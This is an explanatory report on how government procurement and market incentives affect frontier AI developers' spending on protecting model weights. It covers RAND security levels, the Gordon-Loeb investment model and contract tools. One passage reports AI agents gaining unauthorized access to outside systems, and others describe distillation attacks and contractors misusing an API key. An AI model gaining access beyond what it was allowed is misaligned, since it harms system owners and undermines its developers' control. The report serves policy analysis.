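# Government procurement and market incentives for security investment by AI companies

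## What AI developers have to protect, and how governments buy AI

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies from private sellers. It gives governments some influence over the security of artificial intelligence (AI), because a government that buys AI models can require its suppliers to guard those models against theft, tampering and misuse, or favor the suppliers that do. Otherwise, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable current models, largely decide for themselves how much to spend on such protection, and they have reasons to spend less than the public would want.

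*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) places purchasing conditions in the middle of a range from binding law to self-regulation. These conditions burden industry less than a law would, but they apply only to developers that choose to sell to the government. Customers, insurers and investors also press developers to improve security, and governments can help by sharing what they know about attackers. Most of the material on this subject is American, because most frontier developers and their largest government customer are in the United States.

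### The assets and who might want them

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The US research organization RAND focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on weights because they are the product of all the data, computing power and improvements in method that went into training. The report cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense and pay only to run the model, which for models of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

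The theft is also permanent. A developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and tighten filters when it serves a model from its own machines, but not when a stolen copy runs on somebody else's hardware. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, show what a thief could do with that copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, explains that users can bypass the safeguards on such models, which makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

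Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers. Methods exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, and a researcher can reveal one in a single conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. A rival who learns a developer's methods may therefore save years of work.

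Developers collect much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they rarely have exclusive control of it. Keeping the data secret therefore matters less than protecting it from tampering, because an attacker who plants false or malicious examples can change how the finished model behaves. The systems that run models also need protection, because whoever controls them may be able to alter a model, switch off its safeguards or read what customers type into it.

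Attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services. CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that the most advanced American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and it named other states, criminals and terrorist groups as threats to AI infrastructure. Employees and contractors are also a danger because they already have some access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, and the route stayed open for several weeks. They gained use of the model, a much smaller loss than the theft of its weights would have been.

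Distillation lets a rival copy a model without breaking in. The rival sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse China-based companies of doing this to American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies count six such firms and list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Securing the weights does little to stop a customer who only asks questions. The defenses are usage limits and monitoring that can tell distillers from legitimate heavy users.

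### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

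| Level | Attackers it should stop | A control that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff reach weights only through software designed to make copying difficult |
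| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The control at SL4 shows how the higher levels differ from ordinary office security. Frontier model weights take up terabytes. If a physical device limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes over eleven days to copy out, and even an intruder with full control of the software cannot speed this up. Some of the experts considered this measure very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

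They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the level rose. About the top of the scale, some thought SL3 measures would suffice against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND says the levels are an aid to judgment, neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a buyer cannot simply ask for an SL3 certificate. But the lists borrow from rules that the US government already applies to its suppliers. SL3 includes a set of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (SP 800-171) and, for the future, the top tier of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. SL4 includes the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud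 services for federal agencies. Each of these is one item in a long list, so meeting the FedRAMP baseline is not enough to reach SL4.

### Where developers stand

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which belongs to a separate scale from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced them with the model Claude Opus 4, and they cover both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with goals as of May 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It adds that it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

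Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, calls for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to log all critical development work, toughen internal testing and pursue exploratory security projects. Anthropic says it will not commit to SL4 alone because, if one developer stopped to build defenses while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development if it could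 not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability.

Moving beyond SL3 is difficult in practice. In RAND's benchmarks, the weight store is isolated at SL4 and completely disconnected from outside networks at SL5. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It postponed the first phase of its exploratory work from May to September to focus on a broad hardening of existing systems, due by July 2027.

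Outsiders rate the developers' security lower than the companies' language might suggest. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the claim came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow the building of new models.

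These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "most attackers" can exclude China's best operators and Anthropic does not claim in its statements to meet SL4. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the companies fully meet SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. Anthropic sensibly withholds parts of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers, but this leaves customers to rely on the company's word or on an inspector with access.

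RAND's scale also assumes that the intruder is a person or an organization. In 2026 the developers' own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside firm, which gave internet access to models running without their cyber safeguards. Frontier developers now have to contain their models as well as keep thieves out, and a high RAND level would not by itself show that a company can contain its models.

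### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a US federal agency wants a language model to draft replies to letters from the public. The office that will use the tool, usually called the program office, writes down what it needs, and the agency's chief information officer reviews the plan. A contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit the government to a contract, then chooses how to buy. Placing an order under an existing contract is quicker than holding an open competition, in which the contracting officer publishes a solicitation that sets out the work, the factors for comparing offers and the clauses the winner must accept.

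In a solicitation, an agency can make security a pass-or-fail condition of eligibility. It can also give sellers evaluation credit for protection beyond what it requires. The program office and the contracting officer must decide early how to treat security, within any policy that binds them.

The reason is that the agency staff who next rate the offers may use only the factors in the solicitation. If the agency left security out, they cannot prefer a bidder for guarding its weights better. A losing bidder that suspects an unstated factor can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The source selection authority, who is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else, makes the final choice. The contracting officer checks that the winner can perform the work and signs the award.

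Much of the contract's text comes from outside the agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies standard clauses. A council of procurement officials from the White House, the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration oversees the regulation. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, issues policy that agencies must follow when they buy technology, and individual agencies add their own clauses. A change to the regulation or to the budget office's policy affects many purchases at once. Mitch and colleagues therefore begin their model of a federal authorization for AI developers with guidance from the budget office. The acquisition rules would then incorporate that guidance.

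After a contract is signed, staff still cannot use the model until the agency's authorizing official, a senior executive who answers for risks to its information systems, grants an authorization to operate. For a cloud service, the official normally relies on FedRAMP's review and on tests by a third-party assessor, an accredited outside firm. Some sellers complete the FedRAMP review long before they bid, and a solicitation can make it a minimum requirement.

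The contracting officer is responsible for making the purchase fair and lawful, and the authorizing official is responsible for protecting the agency's data and systems. Neither job, as ordinarily defined, includes asking whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the developer's model weights.

### Buying from the developer or through a cloud provider

The agency in this example could contract with the developer itself, which would make the developer the main contractor. Every clause then binds the developer directly, it must obtain authorization for the service it sells, and the agency can demand reports from it after a breach.

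The agency could instead use the same model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which offers models from several developers alongside its ordinary computing services. This is often easier, because the agency may already have a contract with the provider and the provider may already hold the authorization. The cloud provider is then the main contractor, and the developer is its supplier. Security duties bind the developer only through a flow-down, a clause that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers, or through a private agreement between the two companies.

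When a cloud provider hosts the model, the weights are also stored in the provider's data centers, which must be defended too. This doesn't necessarily make the weights less safe, because a large provider may guard its buildings and networks better than a young AI company can. RAND notes that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern cloud platforms.

On either route, the authorization covers the service the agency uses. RAND identifies five settings where a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organization. The training and research settings, where the weights are first created and the developer's own staff work on them, ordinarily fall outside the boundary that the assessor tests. A developer can therefore hold a valid federal authorization for its product without having improved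 the security of the network where it builds its next model.

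## Why developers spend less on security than the public would want

A self-interested company will spend on security until the next dollar no longer pays for itself. For a frontier developer, that point falls short of what the public would want, because much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on people outside the company. Economists modeled the same problem for ordinary information security two decades ago, and their basic model is simple enough to apply to AI.

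### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Suppose that an attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing extra on security. If the firm spends an amount z, the probability falls to S(z, v). A breach costs the firm L. Spending z therefore saves the firm [v − S(z, v)]L in expected losses, and its net benefit is

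[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm chooses the z that makes this figure as large as possible. (In the original, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks at all. A famous AI company can take that chance to be close to one.)

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security buys less protection than the one before. The first dollars each reduce expected loss by more than a dollar and later ones by less, so a firm should stop spending at the point where an extra dollar reduces expected loss by exactly a dollar. The firm should therefore always spend less than vL, the loss it would expect with no extra security.

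For two broad families of the function S, they proved a tighter limit, under which the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL. In the first family, S = v/(az + 1)^β, where a and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. When β is 1, the simplest case, the limit is 25%. In the second family, S = v^(az + 1), and highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm may do best to defend moderately vulnerable information and leave the most vulnerable undefended. Some of RAND's experts doubted that a developer could stop the most capable states. A developer that shares this doubt has a business reason to defend itself only against criminals, even though the public may worry most about theft by foreign intelligence services.

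Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for other functions, and it does not. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built a counterexample from a case in which a fixed sum buys complete security. The best spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, or nearly 100% if one drops a technical condition on the smoothness of S. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, also finds that the best budget rises when attackers use AI to wear down existing defenses.

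So 37% is not an upper limit for an AI developer, but in all these versions the firm still weighs its spending only against its own losses.

Some of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions fit frontier AI badly. They treat security investment as a single decision about a single threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this simplification for attacks that come in bursts. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts, and note that a large enough fixed cost would stop the investment. Moving stored model weights onto an isolated network, as RAND's upper security levels require, has a large fixed cost.

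The formula's most important exclusions are catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A government therefore cannot use it to decide how well to guard model weights that could help somebody build a weapon. The formula can still indicate what a company weighing its own costs would do.

### Losses that fall on other people

The L in the model covers only the firm's own losses. Losses that fall on others are externalities, and a firm that maximizes profit ignores them. Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou added externalities to the model in 2015. According to Bono's summary, they found that the best level of spending for society is higher than the best level for the firm. The White House Council of Economic Advisers accepted the argument. Its 2018 report, *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, warns that externalities "may lead to rational underinvestment in cybersecurity"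 by private companies. Better management would not correct this kind of underinvestment, because the firm has not made a mistake.

Stolen model weights could cause large losses for people outside the company that developed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models safely. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the harm would fall on the hospitals and their patients, most of whom would never have bought anything from the developer. Chemical plants present a similar problem. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant, and Mitch and colleagues cite the danger to people nearby as one motive for the federal security rules that covered such plants until 2023.

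Customers, too, can gain from precautions that they do not fully pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier invests in making the model safer, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Because the firms keep part of the benefit, the supplier may invest less than would be best for the whole industry. Tsoy studies everyday failures such as toxic answers, not catastrophes. But one of Gordon and Loeb's functions has the same mathematical form as Tsoy's, and a developer that protected its model from tampering would face a similar bargaining problem.

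Some security spending does not benefit outsiders, because an attacker who finds one company well guarded may turn to another. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies facing such attackers spend too much on private defenses and too little on sharing what they know about attacks. This weakens the case for rewarding a single developer. If a spy service can take an equally good model from a less careful rival, the careful developer has protected its own business, but the public has gained little. The public needs all the leading developers to be well protected, and none of them has a reason to pay for the others' security.

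### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real developer. The probability that an attack succeeds is S = v/(az + 1), where z is the developer's extra spending on security, v = 0.2, and a = 0.02 per $1 million. An attack then has a one-in-five chance of succeeding if the developer spends nothing extra, and the first $50 million halves that chance. In this example, a breach would cost the developer $5 billion and everybody else a total of $20 billion.

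Spending is optimal when the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar, which gives z = (√(avL) − 1)/a. The developer should spend about $174 million if L is its own $5 billion loss, or $450 million if L is the full $25 billion.

| | Developer spends $174m | Developer spends $300m | Developer spends $450m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Developer's own expected loss | $224m | $143m | $100m |
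| Developer's spending plus its own expected loss | $397m | $443m | $550m |
| Expected loss to everybody else | $894m | $571m | $400m |
| Total cost to developer and outsiders | $1,292m | $1,014m | $950m |

Raising security spending from $174 million to $450 million cuts other people's expected losses by $494 million but leaves the developer about $153 million worse off. At $450 million, the last dollar spent reduces other people's expected losses by 80 cents and the developer's by only 20 cents.

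Anyone who wants to persuade the developer to spend $450 million must therefore offer it at least $153 million in profit. If the developer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs about $510 million in sales that it would not have won anyway. If it must pay for the security first and has only an even chance of winning the business, the sales on offer must be twice as large, or just over $1 billion.

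A partial increase in security spending is much cheaper. Going from $174 million to $300 million leaves the developer about $46 million worse off, which roughly $150 million in extra sales would cover, and gives outsiders about two-thirds of the benefit of the full increase. A modest reward can move the developer part of the way because it loses little by spending somewhat more than it would choose to.

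### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers could supply this reward by paying more for well-protected models, but they would first have to know which models those are. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers lower their offers further.

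Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the idea to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). A vendor can claim that its product is secure, but buyers have no reason to believe it, so they will not pay extra for security. Vendors then have little reason to provide it.

A company choosing a language model can quickly compare answers, speed and price, but it cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has entered the developer's network. Even a successful theft of a model may leave no visible sign, because the thief takes a copy and the original keeps working. Developers' published policies help only a little. Mitch and colleagues found that leading developers assess their models' capabilities differently, set different thresholds for tightening security and plan different controls, so a buyer cannot easily rank them.

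Outside certification can make security visible if the inspection is good. The payment card industry has a common security standard and uses scanning tools to check whether companies comply. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent evaluators found that some of these scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Such a certificate may do more harm than none, because buyers who trust it stop asking questions about security.

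Even customers with perfect information would not pay for all the security the public wants. A law firm that uses a model to summarize contracts cares whether outsiders can read its documents or alter the summaries. If a spy copies the model's weights, the firm's service continues as before, so the firm has no more reason than the developer to pay for preventing harm to strangers.

### What a race does to the calculation

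Security takes time as well as money, and a developer whose precautions slow its research can lose customers to a rival. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers may see security as something that slows them down, and that they have less reason to invest in it if they think their competitors are not investing. They also cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress. Their accounts support the theory but don't show how much protection the companies gave up.

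To see how much a race could matter in the worked example, suppose that every dollar of security spending also costs the developer a dollar of profit, because the delay sends customers elsewhere. The developer's best spending then falls from $174 million to about $108 million. Much of that lost profit is not a loss to the public, because a rival earns it instead. If all the developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. But each would gain by being the one that kept going, which is essentially Anthropic's reason for refusing to commit to SL4 alone.

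The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites theory and empirical studies of other industries in which firms in highly competitive markets also tended to underinvest in safety when fixed costs were high, each further sale cost little and network effects were strong (the product became more valuable as more people used it). Frontier AI clearly has this cost structure, since training a model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. According to the report, firms may also underinvest when the consequences of their decisions arrive much later. The report notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

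Competition can sometimes encourage precaution. In Tsoy's model, competition among the firms that buy the language model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. These firms pay for accidents themselves, so a safer firm has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. But a developer that loses its weights to a spy bears only part of the harm, and its customers could not have seen in advance that it was careless. A race is therefore harmful mainly because developers gain so little from being careful. Mitch and colleagues observe that common requirements can also help if each company trusts that its competitors must meet them too.

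### The case that developers already have reason enough

The opposing view is that developers already have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, because a competitor with a copy could undercut the company that paid for the training. Mitch and colleagues set out this argument before answering it. They add that many frontier developers have the money and skilled staff to defend themselves, and that several have publicly committed to tighten security as their models improve. On this view, a government that rewarded developers for guarding their weights would often be paying for something they would do anyway.

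The worked example partly supports the argument. If a breach would cost the developer $20 billion instead of $5 billion, it would choose to spend about $397 million without any reward. With outside losses still at $20 billion, the public would want it to spend about $582 million, and a reward worth $54 million in profit would raise its spending to that level.

A breach may cost the developer much less than the weights are worth. The developer still has a working model after a theft, and a criminal gang or foreign government would struggle to sell the stolen copy to its main customers, who want a lawful and reliable supplier. Developers also replace their models often, so a theft may hurt sales only for a while, whereas criminals can keep using the copy for as long as its abilities are useful to them. If an intelligence service runs the model in secret, the developer may lose no sales, even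 if the damage to national security is severe.

The argument also leaves out harm to people if someone misuses the stolen model against them. Courts might make the developer pay for some of that harm, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it would still give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

Developers can thus be expected to protect valuable weights against commercial rivals, but the weights' value gives little reason to expect protection against states. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, a security level that is not designed to stop states. This fits the pattern but does not prove that weak incentives are the cause, because SL4 is also technically difficult.

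### Uncertain inputs

Nobody can yet put reliable figures into the formula for a frontier developer. Gordon and Loeb wrote that there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are also hard to estimate. AI developers have hardly any past incidents to work from. RAND counted one or two leaks of weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. That could mean the defenses are working or that nobody has noticed the thefts. Developers also lack the classified intelligence on attackers that governments hold, which could improve their estimates of v. Insurers might otherwise estimate the cost of a breach from past claims, but they have no confirmed theft of this kind to learn from.

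How much protection a dollar buys is equally uncertain. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families describes a real system. RAND's experts disagreed even about the value of limiting the flow of data out of systems that store model weights.

Even the developer's own loss is hard to isolate. Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that Gordon and Loeb obtained their results by separating the information from the rest of the firm's economic activity. This is easier to do for a customer list than for model weights, because most of an AI developer's business depends on the weights.

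Losses to outsiders are the hardest to estimate. Mitch and colleagues observe that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent for how a company's security lapse could seriously harm society. The size of these losses greatly affects the reward. The table changes only the loss to outsiders and keeps every other number from the worked example.

| Loss to outsiders from a breach | Best spending, counting all losses | Profit needed to persuade the developer | Extra sales needed at a 30% margin |
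|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $266m | $27m | $90m |
| $20bn | $450m | $153m | $510m |
| $100bn | $975m | $626m | $2.1bn |

If better security prevents any harm to outsiders, the public will want more of it than the developer would choose. The extra sales needed to close this gap range from $90 million to $2.1 billion, depending on a figure that nobody has measured. A government that believes the lowest estimate could close it with a moderate amount of new business, while one that believes the highest might find it easier to require better security by law. Mitch and colleagues likewise conclude that strict government standards may be justified if policymakers expect frontier AI to cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter methods may be enough otherwise.

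## How a government buyer changes what its suppliers do

A government buyer changes how much its suppliers spend on security by changing what they gain from that spending. According to Mitch and colleagues, companies join voluntary security schemes because membership brings a benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts, that helps justify the cost.

### Tools for rewarding security

| Tool | What the seller must do | What it earns | How it can fail |
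|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Meet a pass-or-fail condition | The right to compete | Too low, it changes nothing; too high, it drives bidders away |
| Evaluation credit | Offer more protection than the agency requires | A better chance of winning, or a higher winning price | Evaluators give security little weight or cannot judge it |
| Price premium | Deliver a better-protected service | More money for each sale | Sales are few, or nobody checks the protection |
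| Payment of security costs | Record its costs and show that they belong to the contract | Repayment, usually with a fee | The seller has little reason to economize |
| Longer or larger contract | Keep up the protection for the whole term | More sales over which to spread fixed costs | The government never buys the full amount |

A minimum standard suits protections that an agency cannot do without. Sellers gain nothing by exceeding it, so most will probably stop there. A high minimum also favors large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Mitch and colleagues add that a government can demand only so much when participation is voluntary, because very strict rules would deter developers.

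Giving credit for security when evaluating bids gives sellers a reason to exceed the minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency is buying a $100 million AI service and will pay $0.8 million more for each extra point on a bidder's security score. If one of two otherwise equal bidders scores 10 points higher, it can charge up to $8 million more than its rival and still win. If the rival has already cut its price to cost, the more secure bidder can recover at most $8 million of security spending from this contract.

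That is a small sum for a frontier developer. The partial increase in security spending in the earlier worked example left the developer about $46 million worse off, so it would have to win six contracts like this one to make up the loss. The credit adds up if many agencies offer it, because a developer that protects its model weights once can cite the same protection in every bid. Rivals may then catch up, in which case nobody earns a higher price, but all the bidders are better protected.

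Agencies usually weigh quality against price by judgment, without publishing a price per quality point, so a bidder cannot know in advance how much credit its security will earn. Evaluators may also reward a well-written description of security that they cannot test. Even so, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks that credit in bid evaluations is often more powerful at first than a minimum requirement. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), she argues that companies change their behavior to gain an advantage before anyone announces a mandate.

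The extra revenue from a price premium depends on how much the agency buys. A contract could list two prices for the same model, with the agency paying the higher one only while the weights stay on an isolated network. At a 5% premium, the developer would earn an extra $5 million on $100 million of use, but only $500,000 on $10 million. The developer has to build the network before it knows how much the agency will buy.

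Cost-reimbursement contracts remove that risk, because the government pays the seller's allowable costs plus a fee. But the government normally pays only its share of security that protects the whole company. If a developer spends $50 million on company-wide security and 2% of its business is under cost-reimbursement contracts, the government would contribute roughly $1 million through overhead charges. The agency can do more by ordering a specific security project and paying for all of it. But federal rules generally require fixed prices for commercial products, so cost reimbursement suits research and custom work better than ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

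Longer contracts help when security has a large fixed cost. If an isolated network costs $30 million and a contract brings $10 million in profit a year, the developer loses $20 million on a one-year contract but gains $20 million on a five-year one. The developer can count on five years of profit only if the government commits to buy for that long. A contract ceiling limits spending without promising any, option years let the government choose whether to extend the contract, and an agency can usually end a contract early for its own convenience. An agency that makes a firm commitment has less freedom to switch to a rival with better security.

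### How a preference becomes a requirement

Tillipman describes three routes by which a government preference can become a condition of doing business with the government. She applies them to a June 2026 executive order on AI, which created a voluntary arrangement for testing powerful models. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, but Tillipman argues that agencies could still use their purchasing terms to require suppliers to participate. The arrangement tests what models can do, but agencies could use the same routes to require better protection of model weights.

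The most formal route is for Congress to pass a statute. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors that wanted federal business had to document how accessible their products were. The law did not regulate products sold to anybody else, but other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

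Tillipman does not measure how much of this change federal buying caused, and the comparison with AI security is imperfect. Any customer who buys software made accessible under Section 508 gets the accessibility too, but an AI developer could choose to secure only the copy of a model that the government uses. If the commercial service runs on the same weights, a thief could steal the less protected copy. A federal rule would therefore have to cover every copy of the weights to protect the model.

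The second route is executive action. The president issues an order, the budget office turns it into policy, and agencies add matching clauses to their contracts. Interim guidance can take effect before the Federal Acquisition Regulation changes. For example, after a presidential order against "woke AI," the budget office issued a memo on unbiased AI. The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to insert a matching clause and warned that it might terminate the contracts of suppliers that did not comply.

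Tillipman uses FedRAMP and CMMC to show how such policies become requirements. FedRAMP began as guidance from the budget office on how agencies should authorize cloud services. It soon became a practical necessity for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. CMMC grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon now enforces it through a contract clause. Both programs survived, so they cannot show how often a preference fades away. Suppliers can also resist a program that survives. According to Tillipman, industry pushback narrowed CMMC and delayed its rollout for years.

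Informal contract terms are the least visible route. An agency can give credit for taking part in the government's tests, and a contracting officer can consider participation when judging whether a company is fit to perform the work. Neither requires a new statute or regulation. The Defense Department can also use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most standard procurement rules. Lawfare observed in its coverage of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the safeguards in these agreements are whatever the two sides negotiate. Informal terms let one determined agency act quickly, but a developer may face different demands from the next agency, and outsiders may never see either set of demands.

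The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models, those with advanced cyber capabilities. Tillipman accepts that test questions should stay secret, because developers would otherwise tune their models to them. She objects to keeping the standard itself secret, because buyers, competitors and courts could not then examine a judgment that affects who wins contracts. If a security standard were secret, developers would also be unable to direct their investment toward meeting it, because they could not tell which improvements would earn credit.

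### Suppliers behind the main contractor

When an agency uses a model through a cloud platform, a reseller or a consulting firm, flow-down clauses can still apply to the model's developer. The Energy Department's AI clause, for instance, applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a developer can be subject to it without signing a federal contract.

Tillipman points out that contractors have reason to pass duties down even when no clause requires it. A main contractor that certifies that a service meets the government's terms needs the developer's cooperation to make that statement true, so it may ask for incident reports, help with audits, separate storage of government data and limits on using that data for training. How much it gets depends on its bargaining power. A large cloud provider can negotiate with a frontier developer, while a small software firm usually has to accept the developer's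 standard terms or choose another model.

The False Claims Act makes it risky to certify security that does not exist. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The law counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so an executive cannot avoid liability by signing without checking. It also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any recovery, which gives employees who know about a false statement a reason to report it.

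Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a service after the seller falsely certifies that it keeps the model weights on an isolated network. If a court finds the service worth $4 million less than the one the agency paid for, the seller owes $12 million plus penalties. If the service was worthless to the agency without that protection, the seller owes $30 million. The seller may also have to defend itself for years, and an agency can bar it from future contracts.

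The statement must be material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. This is why the Energy Department's instructions describe compliance with its AI principles as "material" to eligibility for award and payment. Agencies could describe security promises the same way. But if officials learn that a promise is false and keep paying, the company can argue that the promise was never material.

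The act punishes false statements, so a company with weak security faces little risk under it if the company makes no promises about security. Lawyers may respond by promising less, or by using phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" that are hard to prove false. The threat therefore works best when the duty is precise and somebody can check it, such as a duty to keep every copy of the weights off employees' laptops.

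### Federal sales and developers' revenue

The best-known federal AI deals are the agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI* gives their value as up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on heavily redacted contract papers, reports that the companies' main task was to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence. The companies also agreed to brief officials, take part in crisis simulations and forecast the risks of their own future models.

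The $200 million is a ceiling, so actual payments may be much lower. At the 30% margin used in the earlier example, the full amount would bring $60 million in profit. That would cover the $46 million cost of the partial security increase but less than half of the $153 million cost of the full increase.

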